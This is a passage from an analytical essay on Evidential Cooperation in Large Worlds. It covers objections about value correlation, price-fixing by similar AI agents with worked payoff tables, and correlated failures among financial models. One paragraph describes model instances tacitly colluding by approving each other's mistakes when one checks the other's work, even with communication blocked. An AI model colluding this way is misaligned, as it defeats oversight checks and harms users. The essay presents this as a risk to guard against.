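In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that the real situation is probably like the second row. On DiGiovanni's model of decision-making, agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. DiGiovanni applies this claim to humans and early AIs, and thinks it probably holds for advanced superintelligences too. If the claim is right, most of the gains from compromise disappear.

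In *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*, Jim bases a version of the argument on where the links between agents come from. Suppose Alice plays one prisoner's dilemma against herself as she was before lunch, and another against a stranger from a distant civilisation who also accepts superrationality. Her choice is surely better evidence about her earlier self than about the stranger. Jim compares this to two animals that look and behave exactly alike, which is more often due to common ancestry than to convergent evolution. A common origin also shapes what agents value, so the agents most strongly linked to Alice will mostly want what she wants. Any others are likely to have values she can't predict, so it is hard for her to know how to help them.

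Oesterheld answers a similar worry by arguing that very different kinds of minds can follow the same decision theory. Agents can all follow EDT while caring about completely different things, so their reasoning about whether to compromise could still be linked. This shows that links between agents with different values are possible, but not that they are common. Jim replies that agents who share a decision theory may still form beliefs too differently to be linked.

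Another reply is that even a tiny proportion of linked agents with different values could be an enormous number in a large universe. Jim allows that the gains might then still be fairly large. But in Treutlein's condition, a larger universe multiplies both the gains and the losses, so it can't make a losing compromise worthwhile and only increases the net gain from one that already is.

Making the shared decision more general may help. Jim's Alice can't work out which specific projects distant agents would want her to support, or which of their decisions correspond to hers. In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden suggests resolutions such as avoiding actions that are very harmful by the standards of other value systems. It's clearer what the same resolution would mean for an agent in very different circumstances, and keeping it requires less knowledge of what that agent wants. I find this the most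 promising reply, although it supports fairly modest cooperation and leaves open how strongly the decisions of agents with different values are linked when they consider such a resolution.

DiGiovanni later wrote that the objection "basically holds up", but didn't consider it very important compared with other topics. The Center on Long-Term Risk, the research group where DiGiovanni works, hosts much of the work on this idea but says the idea isn't currently one of its research priorities.

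The objection has less force for AI agents that act for users. Two instances of one model can get their way of reasoning from the same training but their goals from different people, so a strong link between their decisions doesn't imply shared goals. This is true of most of the experiments on similarity scores, where each model has to maximise its own points. The objection matters more for models that act on values they acquired in training, because the training that links their decisions would also give them the same goals.

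### Who pays for the cooperation

Treutlein also finds that two agents who cooperate can leave a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated, as happens in price-fixing. In the traveler's dilemma, "cooperating" means that both sellers charge the top price of \$5, and the payoffs don't include the effect on customers. When the similarity value exceeds two thirds, charging \$5 is the only equilibrium in which both sellers use the same strategy.

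This example shows how much difference third parties can make. Two sellers share 100 customers. Each customer buys one item from the cheaper seller, and if both charge the same price, the sellers split the customers. A seller earns \$3 per item at the high price and \$2 at the low price.

| Prices | Seller's profit | Rival's profit | Extra paid by customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | \$150 | \$150 | \$100 |
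| Seller high, rival low | \$0 | \$200 | \$0 |
| Seller low, rival high | \$200 | \$0 | \$0 |
| Both low | \$100 | \$100 | \$0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a seller's agent that follows CDT charges the low price. Now suppose both sellers use similar models, and whichever price one model picks, the other picks the same price 90% of the time. An evidential reasoner that cares only about its own seller expects $0.9 \times 150 = \$135$ from the high price and $0.1 \times 200 + 0.9 \times 100 = \$110$ from the low price. It charges the high price, and customers should expect to pay \$90 more than if it had charged the low price.

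If the reasoner also cares about the customers, it has to subtract that \$90, weighted by how much it cares. The high price is \$25 better for its own seller, so it should charge the low price if it values a dollar for a customer more than 28 cents for its seller. An agent that valued everyone's dollars equally, including the rival's, would be indifferent, because the high price only moves money from customers to sellers. If the high price also led some customers not to buy, that agent would prefer the low one.

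A reasoner that counts the link to its rival as a reason to raise prices can't consistently ignore its links to other markets. Suppose its choice is also evidence about 100 other markets of the same kind, and both sellers in each are 20 percentage points more likely to charge the high price if the reasoner does. Customers in those markets should then expect to pay a total of $100 \times 0.2 \times \$100 = \$2{,}000$ more if the reasoner charges the high price. Its own seller still gains only \$25, so a reasoner that cares about customers everywhere, but not about other sellers, should charge the low price even if it values a customer's dollar at only just over 1 cent.

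The sellers' agents never need to exchange a message, so an investigator searching for an agreement might find nothing. Instances of a model could also collude without communicating when a company has one check another's work. If each instance would rather have its own work approved, approving the other's mistakes is a form of cooperation that harms the user. Blocking communication between the instances wouldn't remove the evidential reason to collude. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents may collude against users or third parties, and recommend using similarity scores only with safeguards against collusion and with attention to the people affected.

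### Financial systems that rely on similar models

Similar models can also harm others without colluding. Kundu and colleagues raise the possibility of correlated failures in financial markets, citing a 2025 report for the European Systemic Risk Board. If ten funds each have an independent 5% chance of misreading the news and selling everything, the chance that all ten do so at once is about one in ten trillion. If all ten run the same model on the same data, that chance could be as high as 5%. The average number of funds making the mistake is the same in both cases, but a market can absorb one fund selling everything much more easily than ten doing so at once.

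Evidential reasoning could make such a panic less likely. For example, two funds may be deciding whether to sell in a falling market. A fund loses 1% if it sells alone, 10% if both sell, 12% if it holds while the other sells, and nothing if both hold. A causal reasoner sells if it thinks the chance of the other fund selling is more than one third. An evidential reasoner that expects the other fund to match its choice 90% of the time expects to lose 9.1% by selling and 1.2% by holding, so it holds. In this case, cooperation between similar models also protects other investors.

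This works only if the models recognise that they are in the same position. A model that has misread the news may think it has noticed something that other traders have missed. It would then treat its decision to sell as weak evidence about theirs, and the copies of the model at every other fund would do the same.
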